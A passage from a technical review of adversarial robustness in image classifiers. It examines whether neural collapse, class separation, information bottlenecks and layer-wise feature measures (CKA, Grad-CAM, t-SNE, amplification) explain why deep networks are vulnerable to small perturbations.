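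The predicted scale is close to that measured in trained networks. For a CIFAR-10 image $1/\sqrt d$ is 1.8%, and for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels it is 0.26%. The average DeepFool perturbations in the opening section were 2.3% for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of $1/\sqrt d$. Still, there is no large gap between random and trained networks that learned compression is needed to explain.

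Direction compression, as Gao and colleagues use the term, holds up better under this test than within-class compression. A random gradient has a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with any given direction, so a random network is also insensitive to most of the difference between any two images. This insensitivity requires no learning and no special role for the late layers.

Learning can still make a network more fragile. The points in Theorem 6 have a length of about $d$, so a change of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ would be of order $\sqrt d$, as large as the distance between the classes. But the network that fits the labels exactly tolerates only a change of constant size. Gao and colleagues make this comparison themselves, and it is their best evidence that learned compression adds to existing fragility. The evidence comes from a linear network on artificial data, and the added fragility is a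 property of the product of all the layers.

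## Whether training for tighter and better separated classes makes a network robust

Experiments have given little support to either of two predictions about training that compresses each class further. If compression makes networks vulnerable, this training should make them more vulnerable, but if tight, widely spaced classes protect networks, it should make them more robust.

### Collapse with and without robustness

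Su and colleagues compared three kinds of training. They trained a VGG-11 and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, for 400 passes through the data, which is long enough for neural collapse to set in. They then checked whether the last hidden layer's features stayed collapsed when they altered the training images.

With standard training, the features of clean images in each class collapsed to a point, as expected. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel value hardly changed them. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the network misclassified every image, and the features of each true class no longer gathered at a point.

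The pattern reappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the wrong label the network gave them. For example, the mean features of images misclassified as dogs pointed in nearly the same direction as those of real dogs. The angle between them was small compared with the 96 degrees between two class means, although the lengths varied. Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping". They also ran a targeted attack that pushed each class towards the next one on the list, which kept the groups equal in size. The attack succeeded on every image, and the attacked class means were again evenly spread in angle but unequal in length.

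Part of the leap follows from the loss that PGD raises. The gradient of that loss with respect to the last features $h$ is

$$\nabla_h L = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_y ,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the network gives class $j$ and $y$ is the true class. Once a wrong class $j$ has nearly all the probability, the gradient is close to $w_j - w_y$. In a collapsed network these weight vectors line up with the centred class means, so the attack keeps pushing the features from the true class's mean towards the wrong one's. The loss does not explain how such a small change to the image can carry the features so far. The attack carried them roughly from one class mean to another, a distance of about $2/\sqrt{C_l}$ spreads, which grows without limit as the classes collapse.

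Adversarial training also produced collapse. The networks reached 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images, and the features of both clustered around the same evenly spread class means, though the features of attacked images were more scattered.

The third method was TRADES, which dates from 2019. It minimises

$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second, which Su and colleagues weighted by $\beta = 6$, measures how much the network's probabilities differ between the clean image $x$ and an attacked version $x'$. Training drove both terms close to zero, but the within-class variation stayed about ten times as large as under adversarial training, and the class means did not spread out evenly.

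| Training | Clean training images collapse | Attacked training images collapse by true class | Attacked training images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | no | none |
| Adversarial | yes | yes, less tightly | all |
| TRADES | no | no | nearly all |

So collapse neither ensures robustness nor prevents it, and a network can be robust on its training images without collapsing. *CÆNL* (2026) similarly concludes from these results that robustness is a separate empirical question from how compact the clean features are. However, each method changes the whole training objective, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if collapse alone increased.

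The adversarially trained and TRADES networks also did worse on new images, classifying fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, and the features of those images did not collapse. This is robust overfitting, which *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes: accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The decline is worse with perturbations of up to 8/255 than up to 2/255. Collapse also develops late in training, but it doesn't seem to cause the overfitting, because the TRADES networks overfitted without collapsing and the adversarially trained networks regained some robust test accuracy at the very end of training.

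Some evidence suggests that late training improves robustness. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) argues that a collapsed network must be nearly flat around its training points, because nearby images get almost the same output. In its experiments, the network's output varied less late in training, and robustness increased at the same time. This is compatible with the total failure of Su and colleagues' standard networks, because the flat region around each image can grow and still be smaller than 8/255.

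Many ordinary networks never collapse fully. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that within-class variation still did not approach zero in a ResNet-50 trained on two photographic datasets for more than three times the usual number of steps. Nearly all networks with standard training are vulnerable to adversarial perturbation, so full collapse is unlikely to be the cause.

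### Forcing classes apart in hidden layers

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blamed attacks on too little separation. If the features of different classes lie close together, they argued, a small push is enough to change the answer. They gave a ResNet-110 200 passes of standard training and then 300 more with an extra loss. This loss assigns a learned centre $c_k$ to each of the $K$ classes. For images with features $f_i$ and true classes $y_i$, it is

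$$L_{PC} = \sum_i \Big\{ \|f_i - c_{y_i}\| - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\big(\|f_i - c_j\| + \|c_{y_i} - c_j\|\big)\Big\}.$$

The first distance pulls each image towards its own centre. The other two push the remaining centres away from the image and from its centre. Mustafa and colleagues tried the loss at different depths on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255):

| Where the loss acts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
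|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90.8% | 0.01% |
| First convolution | 74.3% | 0.01% |
| First group of blocks | 81.9% | 8.0% |
| Second group | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| Third group | 90.5% | 11.9% |
| Fully connected layer | 91.1% | 13.6% |
| Last three together | 90.5% | 27.2% |

Combining the loss with adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD to 46.7%. Taken at face value, the table suggests that late layers cause much of the vulnerability and that separating the classes in those layers partly fixes it.

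The supporting theory has a gap. Mustafa and colleagues state that a classifier is safe if the closest features of different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart, where $\lambda$ is the furthest an attack within the budget can move the features. This condition is reasonable, but their loss only increases the distance between classes and does not limit $\lambda$. Multiplying all features and centres by ten multiplies both that distance and $\lambda$ by ten, so the classifier is no safer. The loss still falls, because once the images' features are at their class centres, $L_{PC}$ is minus twice the average distance between centres, summed over the images.

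The attack was also weak. It took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value starting at its original level could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking, where a defence merely makes the gradient useless to the attacker. They confirmed that attacks with many steps beat attacks with one, that attackers who knew the network beat those who did not, and that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. An attack that included their own loss lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.1%.

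Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested this defence and dozens of others with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth changes square patches of the image at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks causes the network to misclassify it.

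The two versions of PGD use different losses because cross-entropy can fail. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the true class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every term nearly vanishes. The computer may round the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. A defence can cause this just by enlarging all its class scores, without changing a single answer. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that is unaffected by scale:

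$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{s_1 - s_3} ,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest class scores.

In 48 of the 49 deterministic models they tested, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. Several of these models separate classes in some way. Pang and colleagues drew each class's features towards a fixed centre, with the centres as far apart as possible. Mao and colleagues combined adversarial training with metric learning, which brings images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the results were:

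| Model | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Mao and colleagues, with adversarial training | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Adversarial training alone | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. The first Pang network kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy PGD with automatic step sizes, but only 0.49% when the same attack used the DLR loss. For the network of Mustafa and colleagues, ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts left 17.0% accuracy when each step was a tenth of the budget, but only 4.4% when each step was twice the budget. The layer-by-layer table above therefore mainly shows where the extra loss hinders one weak attack, and is little evidence of which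 layers make the network vulnerable.

These failures do not show that separation does harm, because a standard network already has almost zero accuracy at this budget and can hardly get worse. Adversarially trained networks have room to get worse, and separating their classes did not obviously hurt them. The network of Mao and colleagues was 3.4 percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack than the plain adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The gain is modest, and the two networks may have differed in other details of training. Croce and Hein also measured 53.08% accuracy for a TRADES network of that architecture, at an almost identical budget. TRADES did not produce collapse in Su and colleagues' experiments, so tighter classes are not the only way to improve on adversarial training.

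Researchers continue to propose defences of this kind. *3D-ANC* (2025) sets equal angles between class centres to protect networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds. In image networks, standard training can already produce equal angles on the training images, but Su and colleagues' attacks still succeeded. *CCAR* (2026) argues that spreading classes evenly makes networks vulnerable because it uses all the feature dimensions together. It instead trains each class to use its own block of dimensions. The regions between blocks have almost no activity and are meant to absorb perturbations. As with Mustafa and colleagues' margin, this helps only if an attack cannot easily create activity in those regions.

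### Controlling the geometry one layer at a time

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, reported greater robustness in deeper layers after training each layer separately. They trained the first layer, froze it, trained the second on its output, and so on. No error signal travelled back from later layers. Each layer minimised

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right| + \beta L_{CE},$$

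where $d_F$ is the squared distance between images of different classes, $d_B$ is the squared distance between images of the same class, and $\alpha$ is the target for their ratio. The cross-entropy term used a temporary classifier with fixed random weights. After training all the hidden layers, Ren and colleagues trained a final classifier.

Ren and colleagues used fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and converted to greyscale. As attacks grew stronger, accuracy fell more slowly for the deeper layers than for the first, and a network with ordinary end-to-end training was less robust. They attribute the improvement to compact, well-separated classes.

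However, the loss discourages very compact classes, because Ren and colleagues set the target ratio slightly above one and the absolute value penalises a ratio above the target as much as one below it. For two equally common classes, the ratio of average squared distances is $1 + 2/C_l$. The target of 1.1 that they used in a two-class experiment corresponds to $C_l = 20$, so images scatter around their class mean 20 times as much as the class means scatter around the overall mean. In a collapsed network, $C_l$ is close to zero. If the method makes networks robust, it may do so partly by preventing strong compression.

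The evidence for robustness is also thin. The main experiments used only random noise and the single-step fast gradient sign method. The defence of Mustafa and colleagues was 67.7% accurate under that single-step attack but 27.2% accurate under ten steps of PGD, and AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of their released network to 0.28%. Ren and colleagues measured each layer's robustness by the area under its curve of accuracy against attack strength, which partly reflects accuracy on clean images, where the deeper layers also did better. Layer-by-layer training also changes much more than the distances between classes, so comparing it with end-to-end training cannot isolate the effect of geometry. The results count against the idea that depth alone makes features fragile, but they do not establish that late layers of convolutional networks are robust.

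### The case for discarding detail

The information bottleneck is another kind of compression. It trains a network to keep as little information about its input as it can while still predicting the class. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the class and $Z$ the features at some layer, the aim is to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, and a larger $\beta$ means stronger compression. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) applies the idea to language models and explains why it might help. An input contains robust features, which carry its meaning, and non-robust features, which predict the class but change easily under attack. A bottleneck should filter out the non-robust features.

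In early results, some bottleneck models appeared to beat adversarial training. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) then found signs that their gradients were misleading the attacks, much as in the class-separation defences, and concluded that earlier work had overestimated their robustness. Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, also found that earlier bottleneck methods resisted attacks poorly, and replaced the random noise in those methods with a min-max optimisation. Comparing several bottleneck methods, they found the best robustness at an intermediate $\beta$, near the point where further compression starts to lose much more predictive information. *IB-RAR* (2023) applies a bottleneck only to selected layers and reports that this adds to the robustness of adversarial training.

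An intermediate optimum is hard to reconcile with a rule that compression always helps or always hurts. The objective also doesn't directly control sensitivity. Multiplying a noise-free feature by ten leaves its information about the image unchanged but makes it ten times as sensitive to a perturbation. Adding noise and keeping the features near zero limits this magnification, but only on average over the training images, and an attacker searches for inputs where it is larger. A non-robust feature that predicts the class perfectly can also pass through the bottleneck, because the $I(Z;Y)$ term rewards keeping it.

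### The case against discarding too much

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks discard details that matter. An ordinary adversarial perturbation changes the network's output but not what a person sees. They described the reverse, an invariance-based adversarial example, in which a person sees a different object but the network's output stays the same.

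The two-layer network from earlier, with its score of $0.1x_1 + 10x_2$, has both weaknesses. The mean of class A, $(1, 0.1)$, has a score of 1.1. The point $(-1, 0.12)$ has the same score, although it lies 0.22 from the mean of class B and 2.00 from the mean of class A. Moving an input from the first point to the second therefore takes it to the other class without changing its score.

To find such examples among images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. Its final output has as many numbers as the image, so it loses nothing. The first numbers are the class scores $z_s$, and the classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. Taking $z_s$ from one image and $z_n$ from another, they computed

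$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. The network's ordinary error rate was 29.5%, close to that of VGG-19 and ResNet-18. A gradient-based attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 also found pictures that looked like one image but received approximately the same class scores as another.

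Every hidden layer of the reversible network preserves the whole image, and the network discards information only when it reads off the class scores at the end. Excessive invariance can therefore arise without the late layers gradually losing information. But all the layers together determine which information ends up in $z_s$ and which in $z_n$, so the final step is not the only cause.

Jacobsen and colleagues traced the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to predict the class but not for using all of it. They tested this by adding to each MNIST digit a single pixel whose position revealed the class. Networks learned the training images perfectly. On test images without this pixel, a ResNet's error rate was 73.8% and the reversible network's was 57.1%. They then added a second classifier that tried to predict the class from $z_n$, and trained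 the reversible network to make that classifier fail. This moved evidence about the class into $z_s$ and reduced the error rate to 34.7%.

An information bottleneck would not reliably solve this problem, because a representation that contained only the class would satisfy the objective equally well whether the network computed the class from the digit or from the extra pixel.

Most of these examples involve large changes to the image, so they do not by themselves explain why tiny perturbations work. Reducing a network's sensitivity to tiny perturbations can even make it more vulnerable to invariance-based examples. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that networks trained to resist perturbations within a fixed budget were more vulnerable to these examples than undefended networks. In some examples, a change within the budget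 altered the correct answer, but the network had learned to ignore it.

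## How far an attack moves the features at each depth

Much of the argument that late layers are more vulnerable rests on comparing the features of a clean image and its attacked copy at each layer of the same network. The difference usually grows with depth. Some growth is inevitable, because the attack's budget allows only a small change to the image, and a successful attack must change the class scores enough to put a wrong class first. For example, altering every value by 8/255 moves a typical CIFAR-10 image by only about 6% of its L2 norm. The studies can show how the difference grows between the input and the output, and whether harmless changes to the image grow in the same way.

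### Growth in standard and adversarially trained networks

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) measured how far an attack moves the features in Inception v3, an ImageNet network. They averaged the displacement over 30 images attacked with four gradient-sign steps and a budget of 16/255. It grew from layer to layer, and Gaussian noise caused far less displacement at the top of the network. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes the same growth, with attacked images producing activity in a ResNet-50's feature maps where the clean image produces none.

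Yi and colleagues' comparison of worst-case and random changes predicts this gap between attack and noise. The attack finds a direction that the layers together stretch, so the gap gives no information about any individual layer.

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold the features of a set of clean images at one layer, with one row per image, and let $Y$ hold the features of their attacked copies. After subtracting the mean of each column,

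$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if the attack leaves the pattern of similarities between images unchanged, and 0 if the patterns before and after the attack have nothing in common. Cianfarani and colleagues tested a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, using 20 steps of PGD with budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. With standard training, CKA stayed high in the early layers (up to the first third of the network on the ImageNet subsets) but fell to nearly zero by the final layer. With adversarial training, it stayed high almost throughout and fell only in about the last ten layers (counting normalisation, activation and pooling steps as layers).

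A high CKA in early layers is weak evidence that those layers are robust. The perturbation is tiny compared with the differences between photographs, so CKA must be close to 1 at the input, and it stays there until the perturbation has grown to about the size of those differences. CKA can also be high when the network fails completely. The targeted attack of Su and colleagues moved each class in a collapsed network roughly to the mean of the next class. If it had done so exactly, each class's images would still have shared a single point and those points would still have been evenly spread, so CKA would have been exactly 1 even though the network misclassified every image. The near-zero values that Cianfarani and colleagues found must therefore be partly due to their untargeted attack sending images of the same class to different wrong classes.

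The late peak also depends on the attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) analyzes a ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a layer's features as a combination of a few active units from a large set. Under PGD, attacked images activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many units as clean images in the early and middle layers, and 2.8 times as many in the last group of blocks. Under the single-step fast gradient sign method, the ratio was about 1.3 through most of the network and fell to 1.02 in the last group. If the peak came from a fixed weakness in the late layers, one would expect at least a small peak under the simpler attack.

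### Heatmaps in VGG-16

The claim that two particular layers of VGG-16 are the most vulnerable comes from heatmaps. Renkhoff and colleagues first described the experiment in a short 2022 conference paper, with 93 adversarial examples made from 1,000 ImageNet images. For a longer version published in 2023, they started with five images from each of 1,000 classes and found adversarial examples for 48% of them. In both versions, they made heatmaps of the clean and attacked images at each convolutional layer and calculated the cosine similarity between them. They repeated this with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the adversarial perturbation.

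Similarity generally fell with depth, and it fell further under attack than under noise. Median similarity was lowest at Block4_conv1 and Block5_conv1, the eighth and eleventh of the network's 13 convolutional layers. Both come directly after a pooling step. Similarity partly recovered after them, so the deviation did not increase steadily towards the output.

The heatmaps use Grad-CAM, a method for finding the parts of an image that support a given class. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) defines it, the heatmap for class $c$ at a layer with feature maps $A^k$ is

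$$\max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},$$

where $z_c$ is the class score and $Z$ is the number of positions in a map. The weights $\alpha_k^c$ are gradients that pass through all the later layers. A heatmap at layer 8 can therefore change because layer 12 responds differently, even if the features at layer 8 have barely moved.

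A heatmap also depends on the class it is computed for. *Grad-CAM* includes a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the heatmap for "tiger cat" highlights the cat but not the dog. Comparing that heatmap with the one for the dog would show a large deviation even though the image is the same. If each heatmap is computed for the class the network predicts, a successful attack changes that class and can cause a large deviation in the same way.

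Depth also biases the comparison, because in ResNets Grad-CAM distinguishes classes much less well at shallow layers than at deep ones. A shallow heatmap should therefore change less when the predicted class changes, so the similarity would fall with depth even if the attack affected all layers equally.

Other work confirms that heatmaps can change without the network's decisions changing. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) describes how to train a network to produce misleading heatmaps while keeping its decisions the same. *CF-CAM* (2025) reports that, in tests on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM was the least stable of four heatmap methods when the researchers added noise to the gradients alone.

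Renkhoff and colleagues also print a nonstandard formula for Grad-CAM. It takes the sign of the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights and reshapes the result to the size of the image. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so these gradients do not show where in the image the layer responds. The formula may be a mistake, since they otherwise describe ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps.

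Their count of "compromised" layers is harder to defend. They call a layer compromised if the similarity under attack is below the median similarity under Gaussian noise. Half of the noisy images fall below that median, so noise alone compromises a layer 50% of the time. In the 2022 version, an attack of standard strength compromised a layer only 40% of the time, and an attack of double strength 80% of the time. The 2023 version reports nearly the same deviation at a quarter of the standard strength as at two and four times the standard strength, and less deviation in between. A measure of how far the features move should not fall and then rise as the attack gets stronger.

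Some attacked images fooled the network even though the heatmaps didn't show any layer as compromised. A successful attack changes the features at every layer, so the heatmaps must not have shown some of those changes. Renkhoff and colleagues instead take the result to mean that an attack needs to affect only a few layers.

The attack's design may have contributed to the deviations. The attack came from DLFuzz, a tool for testing neural networks, which is designed to raise the scores of wrong classes and also to activate selected hidden units. The attack was therefore partly meant to produce unusual hidden responses.

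### Overlap on t-SNE maps

*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) compared clean and attacked features on two-dimensional maps. It used two CIFAR-10 networks with standard training. One was a 28-layer WideResNet, and the other was DENSER, which has ten convolutional layers and was designed by evolutionary search. The attack was a 100-step version of PGD with automatic step sizes and a budget of 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. It reduced both networks' accuracy from about 94% to almost zero.

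For each layer, they placed the clean and attacked images on a map with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbours together. They counted a clean image and its attacked copy as overlapping if, on the map, the clean image was closer to its copy than to the nearest clean image of another class. The layer's score is the share of pairs that overlap.

In both networks, the score started near 1 and ended near 0. In the WideResNet, it dropped most steeply in the last of the three groups of blocks. Almost no pairs overlapped after the first block of that group under the L-infinity attack, or after the second under the L2 attack. In DENSER, the L2 score fell mainly in the last few layers. Valentim and colleagues write that differences emerge "early on, in the feature extraction layers", which here means before the final classifier, not near the image. Siddiqui and Breuel used another measure and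 saw a difference after the first block of layers, so where the difference apparently starts depends partly on the measure.

DENSER behaved oddly under the L-infinity attack. The overlap dropped significantly at one of the early convolutions, returned to nearly 1 a few layers later, and then fell to zero by the last convolution. Either the intermediate layers brought the pairs back together or the map exaggerated the first drop. In both cases, the attack had not yet succeeded at the first layer with low overlap.

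A t-SNE map can certainly exaggerate. The method converts the distances $d_{ij}$ between images into affinities,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}},$$

and then arranges the points on the map so that their affinities match these as closely as possible. It chooses the scale $\sigma_i$ separately for each image. If one adds the same constant $C$ to every squared distance, the numerator and each term of the denominator shrink by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$. The affinities do not change, and neither does the map. Suppose an attacked copy lies at a squared distance of 1 from its original, and the nearest image of another class lies at 4. The second distance is twice the first. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, and now the second distance is only 1.5% greater, but the map is the same.

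*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that data with almost no separation between clusters can produce the same map as data with strong separation. It also proves that two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage can produce completely different maps. A sudden drop from one layer to the next therefore does not guarantee that the features changed much.

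These proofs show only what can happen; they do not show that the maps of Valentim and colleagues are wrong. Adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, so a map may still be a fair guide to which images are neighbours. The overall fall in overlap also agrees with the CKA results for a WideResNet of the same design, but the exact layer at which the overlap drops is much less certain. Applying the same overlap rule directly to the original features would avoid the problem. Valentim and colleagues also tested only one trained network of each design, and when they retrained the WideResNet they could not reproduce their results.

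### Where the largest amplification falls

Amplification is a better guide than displacement to what a single layer contributes. Yun and colleagues measured it in ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13, each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They divided each network into stages and calculated

$$d_k = \frac{\|h_k(x')-h_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k+10^{-4}},$$

where $D_k$ is the number of features at stage $k$. For each transition between stages, they set a limit on normal amplification, at three standard deviations above the average for random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more transitions, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The rate was almost 100% for PGD but about 80% for AutoAttack, so roughly a fifth of the AutoAttack images passed through the network with no unusual amplification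 anywhere.

On average, the largest $A_k$ made up 70% of the sum of all the $A_k$, which led Yun and colleagues to hypothesize that attacks cause a few large shifts. But the location of the largest shift varied. The table gives the largest shift's most common location, with its average share of the sum for the smaller and larger network of each pair.

| Dataset | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | VGG-11, VGG-13 |
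|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | final features to class scores (90%, 76%) | final features to class scores (67%, 63%) |
| CIFAR-100 | third to fourth group of blocks (60%, 51%) | fourth to fifth stage (80%, 78%) |
| ImageNet | third to fourth group of blocks (76%, 71%) | input to first stage (53%, 78%) |

In ten of the 12 combinations, the largest shift was in a late layer, which seems to support the view that late layers are more vulnerable. But for the VGG networks, changing the dataset moved the largest shift from one end of the network to the other. Khalooei and colleagues had also found that the most displaced layer of a VGG-19 was one of the first two. Yun and colleagues say their hypothesis depends on the setting.

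Part of the pattern may come from the number of features. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 normally pass 512 features to the final classifier, which turns them into 10 scores for CIFAR-10, 100 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Even if the classifier did not alter the length of a change, $A_k$ would be about 51 on CIFAR-10, 5 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on ImageNet, because $d_k$ is an average per feature. In the ResNets, the largest shift occurred at the class scores only on CIFAR-10, as expected from this effect alone. The comparison with harmless changes avoids this problem because the same factor multiplies both sides.

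The 70% figure also makes the growth look more concentrated than it is, because it uses a sum of amplification factors that multiply from layer to layer. In a network where one transition multiplies the change by 16 and four others each double it, the largest transition makes up 16/24 of the sum, or 67%. But the four doublings together also multiply the change by 16, so they contribute just as much to the final result.

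### From displacement to blame

*DeepDefense* (2025) points out that a small change can grow exponentially with depth, because the stretch factors of successive layers multiply. A late peak is therefore expected even if all the layers contributed equally to the vulnerability. In a chain of ten layers that each double the change, the last layer adds half of the final displacement and the last three add seven-eighths. Yet the layers are identical, and halving the stretch of any one of them, whether the first or the tenth, would halve the final displacement.

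Displacement can even grow when no layer stretches anything, because it divides by the length of the features. In the four-point example from the section on compression, each layer halves the sum $x+y$ and leaves the difference $x-y$ alone. Suppose an attack moves the image $(5, 3)$ by $(-0.5, 0.5)$, a change of length 0.71:

| Features | Clean image | Change | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (5, 3) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 12% |
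| After layer 1 | (3, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 22% |
| After layer 2 | (2, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 35% |

The change is the same in every row, but displacement almost triples because the clean features shrink. Some of the late displacement in real networks could likewise occur because layers remove what the classes have in common. Feature size also makes it difficult to compare networks. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* warns that changing the training or architecture tends to alter the size of all the features.

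*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports that increasing the similarity between clean and attacked features improves robustness, especially near the end of the network. This would be a stronger argument for blaming late layers if the training changed only those layers. But the gradient of a loss on late features also passes back through all the earlier layers and changes them, so the improvement could come from any layer.

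Liao and colleagues removed most of the late displacement without changing the classifier. They trained a second network to clean up attacked images before classification. When they trained it to restore the original pixels, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016 for attacks with a budget of 16/255, but accuracy stayed at about 14%. The classifier's layers amplified the remaining error almost to the level of the full attack. When they trained the cleaning network to restore the original class scores instead, accuracy rose to 69%. These cleaned images differed from the originals more than the attacked images did, but the displacement at the final layer was close to that of random noise.

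A larger change in the image therefore led to a smaller change in the late features, even though the layers were the same. How far the late features move depends on how the change in the image lines up with the directions that the whole network amplifies. The attacks in this test did not take the cleaning network into account, so the accuracy is weak evidence of its value as a defence. The result also doesn't rule out the late layers as the source of the vulnerability, because removing the perturbation from the image would work whichever layers were responsible.

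Features also become less stable with depth when there is no attacker. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, studied a ResNet-18 on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise and fog. For each feature map, they divided the size of its change by the size of the image's change, and called the feature robust if the ratio was below a threshold. The share of robust features fell steadily from the first layer to the last for all 15 types of corruption. Because these corruptions are not adversarial, the ratios don't measure the worst case.

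Yang and colleagues then tested where a repair helps most. Their method looks for filters whose responses stay stable under corruption, keeps the most stable half, and replaces the others with shuffled and flipped copies of these. It then freezes the filters while the rest of the network trains. They applied it at five positions, from 1 at the start of the network to 9 near its end:

| Position of the repair | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
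|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 32.9% |
| 1 | 68.6% | 34.8% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 33.0% |
| 7 | 67.7% | 32.1% |
| 9 | 66.5% | 30.6% |

The repair helped most where the features were most stable and did harm where they were least stable. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is best to intervene before unstable features spread through the later layers. The middle positions show no clear effect, since accuracy on corrupted images varied from 34.2% to 37.6% across eight random seeds of the standard version of the method. But all eight runs beat the unrepaired network, so the benefit at an early position appears to be real.

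The harm at position 9 is harder to interpret. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.7 percentage points there, slightly more than accuracy on corrupted ones. Shuffling and flipping may work for filters that detect edges but ruin those that respond to whole objects. If so, the method would fail in late layers even if those layers caused the instability.

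## Whether early layers still recognise the right class under attack

Attacks usually change early-layer features less than late-layer ones, so a classifier that uses early-layer features may still be right when the full network is wrong. Several experiments have found this. But most used attacks designed to change the network's final output, so the attacker had no reason to change the early-layer classifier's prediction.

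### Readings at early and middle layers

Su and colleagues used PGD to attack standard VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks, reducing their accuracy on CIFAR-10 images to zero. The class-centre classifier at early layers still labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, in both the training and test sets. At these layers, attacked images also clustered as tightly around their true class's centre as clean ones did. The classifier's accuracy fell quickly in later layers.

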